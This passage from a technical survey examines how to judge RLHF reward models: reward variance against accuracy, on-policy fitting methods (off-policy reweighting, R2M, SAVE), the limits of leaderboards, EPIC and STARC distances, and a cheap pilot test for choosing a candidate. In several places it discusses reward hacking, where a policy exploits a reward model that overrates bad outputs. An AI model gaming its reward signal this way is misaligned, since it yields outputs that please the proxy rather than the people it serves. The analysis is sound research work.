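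| Experiment | Variance and ground-truth gain | Average of variance and accuracy, and ground-truth gain | Largest to smallest ground-truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | 0.94 | 50, 75, 100, 25, compressed, 0 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.89 | 75, 25, 50, 100, compressed, 0 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.29 | 75, 100, 50, 25, compressed, 0 |
| Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B as ground truth | 0.39 | 0.73 | 100, 75, compressed, 25, 50, 0 |

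The reward model trained without on-policy data came last in all four experiments, even behind compressed ArmoRM. This is better evidence for fitting the reward model to the policy than any of the correlations, though the ranks don't show how large the differences were, and the experiments share much of their data. Using only on-policy data gave the best result in just one experiment, possibly because training only on the policy's own outputs gives the reward model few examples of better ones.

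The experiments don't settle whether the on-policy data helped by raising variance or by raising accuracy. With Pythia-2.8B, the five trained reward models rank in the same order on both measures, so neither measure predicts their gains better than the other. When the policy is fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, the five variances all lie between 0.685 and 0.755, but on-policy accuracy falls from 70.2% to 56.7% as the share of on-policy data falls. The order of the ground-truth gains matches the order of accuracy except for one swap, and has almost no relation to the order of variance. High accuracy is not enough when variance is low, though, since compressed ArmoRM came fifth in three of the four experiments.

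### Changing the policy's fine-tuning data

Moving the policy closer to the reward model's data can also raise reward variance. For Pythia-1B, the variance under the 0% reward model is 0.374 when the policy was trained on AlpacaFarm, and 0.746 when it was trained on the preferred outputs in the reward model's training set. On-policy accuracy hardly changes, going from 55.3% to 56.7%.

This comparison changes both the policy and the reward model, because Razin and colleagues started each reward model from a copy of the fine-tuned policy. ArmoRM provides a cleaner test because it was the same in both cases. Its variance rose by about a third, from 0.239 to 0.317, so the policy's fine-tuning data does affect variance when the reward model is fixed. The rest of the doubling could come from either change.

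The result also fits the explanation, suggested by the crossed experiment, that a reward model spreads its scores more widely on outputs resembling its training data. The change raised the 0% reward model's variance to the second highest of the six, but training with it still produced the smallest ground-truth gain. Razin and colleagues observe that reward models with high off-policy accuracy but low on-policy accuracy tend to cause reward hacking.

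### Why the fit does not last

Variance and accuracy are averages over the policy's outputs, so both change when training changes the policy. Suppose training multiplies each output's initial probability by $e^{\eta r(y)}$ and rescales the results, with $\eta$ growing from zero as the policy moves. Then

$$\frac{d\bar r}{d\eta} = \mathrm{Var}[r(y)], \qquad \frac{d\,\mathrm{Var}[r(y)]}{d\eta} = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)^3\big]$$

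The second quantity is positive when a few outputs score far above the rest and negative when a few score far below. Variance therefore tends to grow while good outputs are rare and shrink once they are common. With a pass/fail checker, variance peaks at a 50% success rate and then declines. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) reports the same decline for learned reward models. Late in training, a policy's outputs for a prompt become more alike, and the reward model often gives them nearly identical scores.

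Accuracy changes for a different reason, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* analyses. No setting of a reward model's parameters matches human preferences on every possible output. Training on the initial policy's outputs finds the setting that fits best on those outputs, but after the first update a different setting would generally fit the policy's new outputs better. Collecting more comparisons of the old outputs doesn't close this gap, even with unlimited data. (If some setting did match human preferences everywhere, it would be the best one for every policy, and enough data would find it.)

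The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta had annotators compare outputs from recent versions of the chat model in weekly batches and retrained the reward model on the new data between rounds of RLHF. Each round requires more human labels, so later methods try to update the reward model without them.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

The method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* keeps the original comparisons but changes how much each one counts. It trains a reward model as usual, updates the policy a set number of times, and then retrains the reward model with a weight on every comparison. For a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$, the weight is

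$$w = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_c|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the initial one to write the chosen output and half as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. With enough data, the weighted loss equals the loss on new comparisons of the current policy's outputs. The cycle then repeats.

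The weakness of this method is that the weights can become very large. The paper's bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight $W$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Suppose the current policy has become 1% more likely to write each token of two 200-token outputs. The weight is then $1.01^{400}$, or about 54. If that is the largest weight, keeping the bound the same would take nearly 3,000 times as many comparisons as with a largest weight of 1. Raising the weights to a power below 1 makes them less extreme, but they then correct for only part of the change in the policy.

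The correction is also limited by which outputs the dataset covers. It is valid in principle, because language models give every possible output some probability. But if the initial policy never wrote in the style that the current one has adopted, the dataset contains no outputs in that style to weight more heavily.

On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, policies trained with this method did significantly better than those trained with ordinary PPO, DPO and two related methods. The paper doesn't claim that the correction guarantees the best possible policy.

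### Feeding the policy's internal state to the reward model

Huang and colleagues leave most of the reward model alone and give it an extra input, the policy's hidden states. These are the numbers that the policy computes internally as it processes a text. Huang and colleagues found that outputs with similar hidden states in the policy's deeper layers tend to get similar reward scores. Their method, R2M, works as follows:

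1. The policy writes several outputs for each prompt, and the algorithm stores the hidden states from its last layer.
2. A small attention layer combines these states with the reward model's own internal summary of the output. At first the score relies on the reward model's summary alone, and the combined version gains weight as training proceeds.
3. After the policy update, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring outputs in each group become a new preference pair.
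4. The algorithm trains the attention layer and the final scoring layer on these pairs. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, which keeps the cost low.

Scores bunch together late in training, so Huang and colleagues add a term to the loss that is meant to spread them out. The term first divides the scores in a group by their standard deviation, so making every gap ten times wider would leave it unchanged. It therefore doesn't directly reward a higher variance, though it can encourage one output to stand out from the others. The ordinary Bradley-Terry term does widen the gap between the top and bottom outputs.

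On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, R2M raised the win rate by 5.2% to 8.0% compared with plain RLOO, or by 2.9% to 6.1% after correcting for answer length. On a summarisation task, it raised the win rate by 6.3%.

### Using the reward model's scores as labels

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updates the whole reward model, again without new human labels. Its method, SAVE, gives the reward model a second output, which estimates the average score of the current policy's responses to a prompt. In each training step, the policy writes 16 responses per prompt. Responses that score above the estimate become positive examples, and those below it become negative ones. The algorithm skips any prompt with only one kind.

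It also leaves out scores close to the estimate, because these are the least reliable. At the start, a score must differ from the estimate by at least 1.1 points to count. This threshold falls to zero halfway through training. The reward model then learns to score the positive examples above the estimate and the negative ones below it. The updated reward model rescores the 16 outputs, and the policy learns from the new scores.

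The estimate is meant to prevent a mistake that comes from always pairing the highest and lowest scores. In one of the paper's examples, the policy has to name the topic of a passage and writes "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". Both are correct, and they score 7.469 and 7.719. Treating one as good and the other as bad would train the reward model to score correct answers differently because of their wording. The estimated average score for the prompt is 5.375, so SAVE counts both as positive. R2M pairs the highest and lowest scores, so it can make this mistake.

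Wang and colleagues started from a public 3B reward model that averaged 76.0 on six benchmarks. SAVE raised this average to 76.7 with outputs from Qwen2.5-3B and to 77.3 with outputs from Qwen3-4B. Further training on a fixed preference dataset raised it to 76.4. When only the reward model was trained and the policy stayed fixed, the average was 76.4 with Qwen2.5-3B and 76.5 with Qwen3-4B, so using outputs from a changing policy added 0.3 and 0.8 points.

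They then measured how often the trained policies beat GPT-5.2 on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table gives win rates corrected for answer length, with uncorrected ones in brackets.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, original reward model | 16.31 (24.41) | 51.68 (59.81) |
| GRPO with R2M | 17.45 (21.05) | 52.00 (62.26) |
| GRPO with SAVE | 17.85 (21.59) | 53.28 (62.69) |
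| GRPO from the start, finished SAVE reward model | 20.20 (27.72) | 54.24 (62.40) |

Updating the reward model during training improved Qwen3-4B's results on both measures, but it lowered the uncorrected win rate of Qwen2.5-3B. R2M's gains over GRPO are smaller here than the gains over RLOO reported by Huang and colleagues. None of these figures has error bars.

The last row complicates the case for continuous updates. A new policy trained with the final reward model, held fixed, beat the policy that had trained alongside it in three of the four comparisons. The new policy may have done better partly because it had the improved reward model from its first step. The reward model's quality seems to have mattered more here than whether it kept up with the policy.

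Wang and colleagues didn't measure reward variance, so it is also unclear whether SAVE raises it. Its loss widens the gap between positive and negative examples but draws the scores within each set together. SAVE requires a modest amount of extra computation, increasing training time from 26 to 29 hours and peak memory from 50 to 62 gigabytes.

### The costs of a close fit

A reward model fitted to one policy can rank other models' outputs poorly. With Pythia-1B, the reward model trained only on on-policy pairs ranked 54.6% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, not far above chance, while the one trained only on UltraFeedback pairs reached 74.6%. R2M's reward model depends even more on its policy, since it needs the hidden states of the policy it trained with. SAVE shows that fitting doesn't always cause this problem, because its reward model improved on fixed benchmarks and could train a new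 policy. But the new policy started from the same language model as the original policy, so the result doesn't show how well the reward model would train a policy that started from a different language model.

Widening the score gaps can also go too far. If 90% of annotators prefer one output, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a gap of 2.2 points, but if only 60% do, the gap is 0.4. A policy's outputs may therefore get similar scores because people really disagree about them, and a wider gap would then express a confidence that the annotators don't have. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train a reward model to predict this disagreement separately from quality. (The "variance" in their title is uncertainty about a single output, not the spread of scores over a policy's outputs.)

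A fitted reward model may also score some good answers unreliably. If the policy never writes a certain kind of good answer, no on-policy comparison will include it, so the reward model isn't trained directly to score it. Mixing in outputs from other models reduces this risk, and results for the 75% reward model suggest that adding a modest share of them can keep most of the benefit of on-policy data.

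Methods that use the reward model's own scores as labels may also reinforce its errors. Wang and colleagues argue that a policy in training drifts towards outputs the reward model misjudges, which makes those outputs useful for correcting it. Their proof assumes this drift. But an output the reward model overrates will usually score above the prompt's average, so SAVE will treat it as a positive example. Only information from outside the reward model, such as a new human comparison, can show that the score was wrong.

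## What a ranking made without the policy can and cannot tell

A leaderboard is the cheapest guide to choosing a public reward model. Razin and colleagues argue that such rankings have a fundamental limitation, because they take no account of the language model that the reward model will train. The argument has five steps:

1. How fast a policy learns depends on the reward variance.
2. One reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another.
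3. Two reward models can therefore change places: one teaches the first policy better, and the other teaches the second policy better.
4. A leaderboard puts the two reward models in a single order.
5. So no leaderboard order is right for every policy.

The theory guarantees that learning will be slow when variance is low, but not that it will be fast when variance is high. In the experiments with Pythia-2.8B, however, variance predicted the proxy gains almost perfectly and the ground-truth gains less well.

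Variance depends on the policy by definition, and the differences between policies are large in practice. In the crossed experiment, the normalised variance of GRM-Gemma-2-2B ranged from 0.249 to 0.500 across six policies.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two alone, because every reward model might lose variance on the second policy by the same factor. Razin and colleagues fill this gap with their swap theorem, but they prove it for tabular policies and exact gradients.

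When the better of two reward models for one policy is the worse one for another, any single ranking of the two is wrong for one of the policies. No ranking can therefore be right for every policy if the policies in the theorem are included, but this tells us little about ordinary language models. The crossed experiment provides an example with real models. RewardBench places GRM-Llama-3.2-3B above RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which is the right order for training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct but the wrong one for Pythia-1B, with both RLOO and GRPO.

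### How often the order changes

A ranking that is wrong for some policies may still be a good guide for most of them. The four reward models in the crossed experiment form six pairs, which gives 36 comparisons over the six policies. With RLOO, RewardBench's order matched the order of mean ground-truth gains in 28 comparisons and was wrong in seven, with one tie. Guessing would get about half right. In four of the seven mistakes, the error bars of the two reward models don't overlap.

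RewardBench ordered each pair of these four reward models correctly for at least four of the six policies. Any other benchmark that gave one ranking for all six policies would therefore have made at least as many mistakes as RewardBench's seven.

This result probably makes leaderboards look more reliable than they are, since Razin and colleagues deliberately chose reward models with widely different scores. Scores near the top of a leaderboard are much closer together. In Malik and colleagues' table for RewardBench 2, the scores from sixth to fifteenth place range from 78.4 to 75.3. A small difference in how well two reward models fit a policy could easily outweigh a one-point difference in score. However, the POLAR experiment by Dou and colleagues covered larger policies, and 19 of its 21 pairs of reward models kept the same order throughout.

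### What accuracy still protects against

Even if accuracy doesn't determine training speed, it is still desirable because more accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking, as Razin and colleagues agree. How much protection accuracy gives depends on which outputs the reward model gets wrong and how long training lasts.

Suppose a policy has two possible outputs for a prompt. It writes an acceptable answer, worth 0.5, in 9,999 of 10,000 cases, and a bad answer, worth −1, in the remaining case. A reward model scores the acceptable answer correctly but gives the bad one a score of 1. The reward model's accuracy on pairs sampled from the policy is 99.98%, but if training with a KL coefficient of 0.05 ran to completion, the policy would write the bad answer 69% of the time. A low test error therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy, even when the test outputs come from the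 initial policy.

A short run would hardly be affected. Without a KL penalty, a tabular policy would need about 10,000 units of time to write the bad answer half the time, compared with 3 or 4 units for the successful runs in the earlier four-output example. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a general version of this. Suppose that a proxy reward and the ground truth disagree only on a set of outputs $\mathcal{Z}$, by at most $\Delta$. Training on either reward then produces nearly the same policy up to time $T$, with a total variation distance of at most $\epsilon$, if

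$$\pi_{\theta(0)}(\mathcal{Z}) \;\le\; \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here each output has a feature vector, and $B$ is the length of the longest one. For $B=1$, $T=1$, $\Delta=2$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the initial policy has to write the misjudged outputs less than once in 2 million samples. The requirement becomes much stricter as training gets longer. (In a neural network, a rare fault such as padding can also spread faster than this, because learning it on one prompt affects others.)

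A benchmark normally counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. Shang and colleagues instead sort reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. Errors on outputs that the initial policy almost never produces are benign. Errors on outputs whose proxy reward is below the policy's initial average are usually benign too, because training makes those outputs less likely. The exception is an output that is actually the best one.

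An error in the reward model can help when the policy writes a mediocre output much more often than the best one. Suppose the policy writes the best output, which has a reward of 1, 1% of the time and a mediocre output, which has a reward of 0.6, half of the time. All other outputs have a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.31. For a tabular policy, an output's logit rises at a rate equal to its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.0069 for the best output and 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145 for the mediocre one. Training on the true reward therefore moves the policy towards the mediocre output, and Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can stay near such outputs for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre output 0 would prevent this move. The error helps less when the policy already writes the best output often, so its value depends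 on the policy too.

Measuring accuracy on the policy's own outputs would not fully solve the problem. Razin and colleagues prove that for any initial policy, any distribution of output pairs and almost any two accuracy values, some reward model with the first accuracy trains the policy arbitrarily slowly and some reward model with the second trains it fast. In the most extreme case, the slow one ranks every pair correctly and the fast one ranks almost every pair wrongly, though the fast one must still give its highest score to a good output. Razin and colleagues add that accurate reward models aren't inherently bad for training.

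A very low benchmark score is still a good reason to reject a reward model, as the PPO runs with flipped labels showed. Malik and colleagues say accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training.

However, the cut-off should be low, because a reward model that scored only 49.8 on RewardBench 2 trained Tulu 3 8B SFT about as well as the best ones. A reward model may also score badly because it is weak in an area that matters little for the planned training, such as safety. It is reasonable to drop candidates that score close to the 25 expected from guessing, but not those that are 10 or 20 points below the top scorer.

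### Best-of-N sampling

For best-of-N, one policy-independent statement is exactly true. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly is optimal whatever the policy, as Razin and colleagues show in a short proof. Let the policy write $N$ candidates $y_1,\dots,y_N$. A perfectly accurate reward model puts them in the same order as the ground truth, so the candidate with its highest score, $\hat y$, is also truly the best:

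$$r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,\hat y) = \max_i\, r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y_i)$$

A perfect reward model selects the candidate with the highest ground-truth reward from any set of $N$ candidates, so no other reward model can do better on that set. The perfect reward model therefore also does at least as well on average, whichever policy generates the candidates.

The proof does not cover the order of imperfect reward models, which can depend on the policy. The ab and cd models from the four-output example each rank three of the six pairs correctly. The table gives the average ground-truth reward of the output that best-of-2 returns when it breaks ties at random.

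| Policy | ab model | cd model | Perfectly accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Q | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

P usually writes a and b, so it needs a reward model that can tell those two apart, while Q needs one that can tell c from d. Both get the same result from a perfect reward model.

An extension of the proof gives some imperfect reward models an order that holds for every policy. Leaving ties aside, suppose reward model A correctly ranks every pair that B does, and perhaps more. Given the same candidates, A can never choose a worse one than B does, because B would then have ranked those two correctly and A wrongly, contradicting the assumption. A is therefore at least as good as B for best-of-N with every policy. But two reward models on a leaderboard will usually each get some pairs right that the other gets wrong. A higher overall accuracy then means only that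 one of them made fewer mistakes on the benchmark's outputs.

This may matter less for best-of-N than for training, because best-of-N picks the highest-scoring output from a fixed policy, and the size of the score gaps doesn't affect the choice. The correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results is encouraging, but it comes from one policy.

### Comparing whole reward functions

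Researchers who study reinforcement learning outside language models have also looked for ways to judge a reward function without training a policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes differences caused by potential-based shaping, which don't affect optimal behaviour, and then calculates how strongly two reward functions correlate.

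In RLHF, where a whole output counts as one action, removing shaping amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score. If $\rho$ is the correlation that remains, the distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

This is 0 for two reward functions that differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

Computing the correlation requires choosing a distribution of outputs, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. This choice can determine which reward model looks better. The next table gives the EPIC distance of the ab and cd models from the ground truth for three coverage distributions.

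| Outputs used for the comparison | ab model | cd model |
|---|---|---|
| All four equally often | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| As often as P writes them | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| As often as Q writes them | 0.66 | 0.07 |

The two reward models have the same EPIC distance when coverage is equal. When the coverage comes from one of the policies, the reward model that trains that policy faster has the smaller distance. EPIC doesn't require a training run, but in this example it ranks the reward models correctly only if the policy is known.

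Gleave and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance also gives an upper limit on regret, the true reward lost by optimising the wrong reward function. The limit is proportional to the distance and to a constant $K$. For every output, $K$ must be at least the ratio of its probability under either optimal policy to its probability under the coverage distribution. If an output appears once in a million samples from the coverage distribution and an optimal policy writes it half the time, $K$ is at least 500,000 and the limit is too loose to be of much use. The limit applies only to optimal policies, so it describes where training could end but not how long it takes.

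Their experiments used a maze in which an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four reward functions by different methods: regression on reward labels, preference comparisons, and two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert behaviour. They designed a fifth, Mirage, to get misleading results from measures like EPIC. Mirage equals the true reward almost everywhere but gives a larger reward near a false goal. The false goal is across the wall, far from the agent and away from the best route to the true goal. The table shows each reward function's distance from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, and the true return of a policy trained on it. A policy trained on the true reward gets a return of −5.2.

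| Reward function | Random moves as coverage | Expert moves | Mixture | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.5 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

Every column of distances ranks the four learned reward functions in the same order as the returns do. This is good evidence that a comparison without training can identify reward functions that are poor in general. But Mirage looks like the best of the five with either random or expert coverage, although it produces nearly the worst policy. Only the mixture of random and expert moves reaches the false goal often enough to reveal the problem.

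The AIRL results also resemble the problem of matching a reward model to a policy. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its reward functions did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished reward functions failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the moves the original policies made but not for the different moves a new policy tried.

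Later work improved the distance using more knowledge of the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on situations outside their training data, where the rewards are unreliable. Its method, DARD, avoids impossible situations by using information about which moves the environment allows.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on worst-case regret as the paper defines it. STARC distances give both, and the limits hold for every pair of policies. But a worst-case guarantee has drawbacks for language models because it has to cover every possible text. A single nonsense text that the reward model greatly overrates can make the worst case bad, even if no realistic training run would ever produce it. STARC distances also treat two reward functions as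 identical if one is a tiny multiple of the other, so, like EPIC, they can't measure teaching quality.

Both groups object to judging a reward function by training a policy with it, because the method can't distinguish a bad reward from a failure of the training algorithm. This is a problem for someone who wants to know whether a reward function captures human preferences. But a developer choosing a reward model for training needs to know if training fails because the reward model scores the policy's outputs almost identically, even if its judgments are all correct.

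### Testing reward models on the actual policy

Razin and colleagues leave a robust method of evaluation to future work, but their experiments suggest a cheap test that a developer could run before choosing:

1. Take 500 of the planned training prompts and sample 10 outputs for each from the initial policy.
2. Score the 5,000 outputs with every candidate reward model.
3. For each candidate, calculate the variance within each prompt, average it over the prompts, and divide it by the variance of all 5,000 scores.
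4. Pick one pair of outputs per prompt, obtain trusted judgments of which is better, and calculate each candidate's on-policy accuracy.
5. Train the policy briefly with the two or three most promising candidates.

For the variance within a prompt, the estimate should divide by one less than the number of outputs:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Suppose the ten scores are 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1 and −3. Their average is 0 and their squares add up to 18, so the variance estimate is 18/9 = 2. Dividing by 10 instead would give 1.8. Estimates made that way are 10% too low on average, because the scores lie closer to their own average than to the policy's true average. With only two outputs per prompt, they would be 50% too low on average.

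The next table gives invented results for three candidates.

| Candidate | Leaderboard score | Average variance within prompts | Variance of all scores | Share within prompts | On-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 72% |
| B | 82 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 68% |
| C | 75 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 0.60 | 55% |

Reward model A ranks first on the leaderboard but gives this policy's outputs nearly the same scores. C spreads their scores widely but is hardly more accurate than chance at picking the better output. B is therefore the obvious choice for a pilot run.

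Reward model A is worth checking further before the developer drops it. Its low share could come from large differences between prompts, which don't affect the advantages. The developer could have A score a few other models' answers to the same prompts. If those scores vary widely within each prompt, A's narrow gaps are specific to this policy. If they vary just as little, A may need a larger scale or a smaller KL coefficient.

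With 500 comparisons, an accuracy of 68% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the data can't establish that A is more accurate than B. They do show that C is worse than both. Accuracy is also limited when the people providing the trusted judgments often disagree about which output is better, because no reward model can agree with both sides. A strong language model could judge many more pairs, but any bias it shares with a candidate would raise that candidate's measured accuracy.

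The sampling takes little time. If each output has at most 512 tokens, the policy generates at most 2.56 million tokens, which takes 43 minutes at 1,000 tokens per second. The same outputs can be reused for every candidate. A single RLOO run in the crossed experiment needed about 16,600 outputs as well as the updates to the policy. Three pilot runs of that length with each of two candidates would need about 99,000 outputs, so it makes sense to eliminate the weaker candidates first. Human judgments may take longer than the sampling. If each comparison takes three minutes, 500 of them take 25 hours.

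Skipping the pilot would be risky because no known formula reliably combines variance and accuracy. One candidate is the earlier approximation that, for a given KL coefficient, the ground-truth gain is proportional to $\rho\,\sigma_{\mathrm{RM}}$. If the rewards are jointly normal, an accuracy of $a$ corresponds to a correlation of $\rho = \sin(\pi(a-\tfrac12))$. With the share within prompts as the variance, $\rho\,\sigma_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is 0.20 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.12 for C, which supports choosing B.

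The same formula does poorly on the six reward models that Razin and colleagues used to train Pythia-2.8B. Its rank correlation with the ground-truth gain after one epoch is 0.49, compared with 0.71 for variance alone. This is mainly because it overrates the compressed version of ArmoRM, which gets nearly all its variance from half the prompts. A developer should therefore also count the prompts with almost no variance, which the average can hide.

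Very low variance suggests that training may be slow. Higher variance removes that particular concern, but no variance threshold guarantees fast learning, because the theorem sets no upper limit on training time and high variance may come from the wrong preferences.

A pilot can also mislead if it is much shorter than the real run, because a candidate that gains quickly may level off early. Recording both the proxy reward and the trusted judgments helps explain a poor result. If neither improves, the reward variance may be too low. If only the proxy reward improves, the reward model is probably rewarding something other than quality.

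A developer who can't run the test can reduce the risk by averaging several reward models. Razin and colleagues note that this makes a prompt's scores less likely to all be close together. In the four-output example, the average of the ab and cd models scores a and c at 0.75 and b and d at 0.25. Training on this average initially raises the ground-truth reward at a rate of 0.0425 for P and 0.06 for Q. For each policy, that is about half the rate with the better reward model and many times the rate with the worse one.

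### How benchmarks have responded

RewardBench 2 goes beyond accuracy in its Ties section, which contains 102 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether the reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers.

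Suppose a reward model gives two correct answers 5 and 3 and two wrong answers 2.5 and 2.4. It ranks both correct answers above both wrong ones, but the gap between the correct answers is 2 points, while the lower correct answer beats the higher wrong one by only 0.5. A policy trained with it would learn to prefer one colour to another as well as to answer correctly. If the lower correct answer scored 4.8 instead, the reward model would pass both parts.

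Malik and colleagues cite the work on reward variance as one reason their Ties section looks at the distribution of scores. Ties ranks reward models differently from the overall average. The model with the highest average in their published table scores 81.2 on Ties, lower than nine of the other 20. Ties looks beyond accuracy, but every reward model scores the same prepared answers, so the section doesn't measure how reward variance depends on the policy. Ties scores also correlated less with best-of-N results than scores on most other sections did. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the choice of tasks, none of which directly tests the skill that Ties measures.

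Their advice to developers does take the policy into account. They recommend reusing the top reward model's recipe, meaning its training data and settings, to train a new one that suits the developer's own policy, rather than downloading the top model itself. They found that PPO lost most of its gain when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy. Their experiments also suggest that some parts of a recipe transfer well. Combining the Skywork and Tulu preference data gave a higher average benchmark score than either dataset alone for every starting model they tried. Training for two epochs instead of the usual one sometimes helped too.

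Other strengths come from the starting model, so copying the recipe doesn't reproduce them. In mathematics, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct beat even the 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama and Tulu models. A developer who applies the Qwen models' recipe to a Llama policy may lose that advantage. The recipes' benchmark scores also measure accuracy on fixed outputs, so developers still need to test which recipe works best for their particular policy.

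Another weakness of a fixed ranking is that developers can tune their reward models to do well on it. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed more closely for the reward models they trained themselves than for other developers' models. They see this as a possible sign that some developers had tuned their models to the older version.

Work published in 2026 mostly keeps the single score. *RM-OPD* (2026), an October paper on training reward models, evaluates them on eight public benchmarks with 35,184 samples in total, and reports accuracy on 16 subsets and the average. *Personalized RewardBench* makes the ranking depend on whom the answers are for, but not on the policy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists correlation with policy models among the requirements for a good benchmark, along with varied tasks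 and sensitivity to small changes.

The metrics that Shang and colleagues developed also account for how much each ranking error harms policy-gradient training. On several datasets and with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these metrics usually predicted performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did. Some correlations were still weak, and Shang and colleagues conclude that evaluating reward models robustly remains difficult.

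Wang and colleagues report benchmark scores separately for two policies, but these scores show how each policy's outputs changed the reward model, not how well the reward model trained each policy. A leaderboard could report variance and on-policy accuracy for several common starting policies without training any of them. For five policies, its organisers would need to generate 25,000 outputs and collect judgments on them only once, and could then reuse the set for every new reward model.
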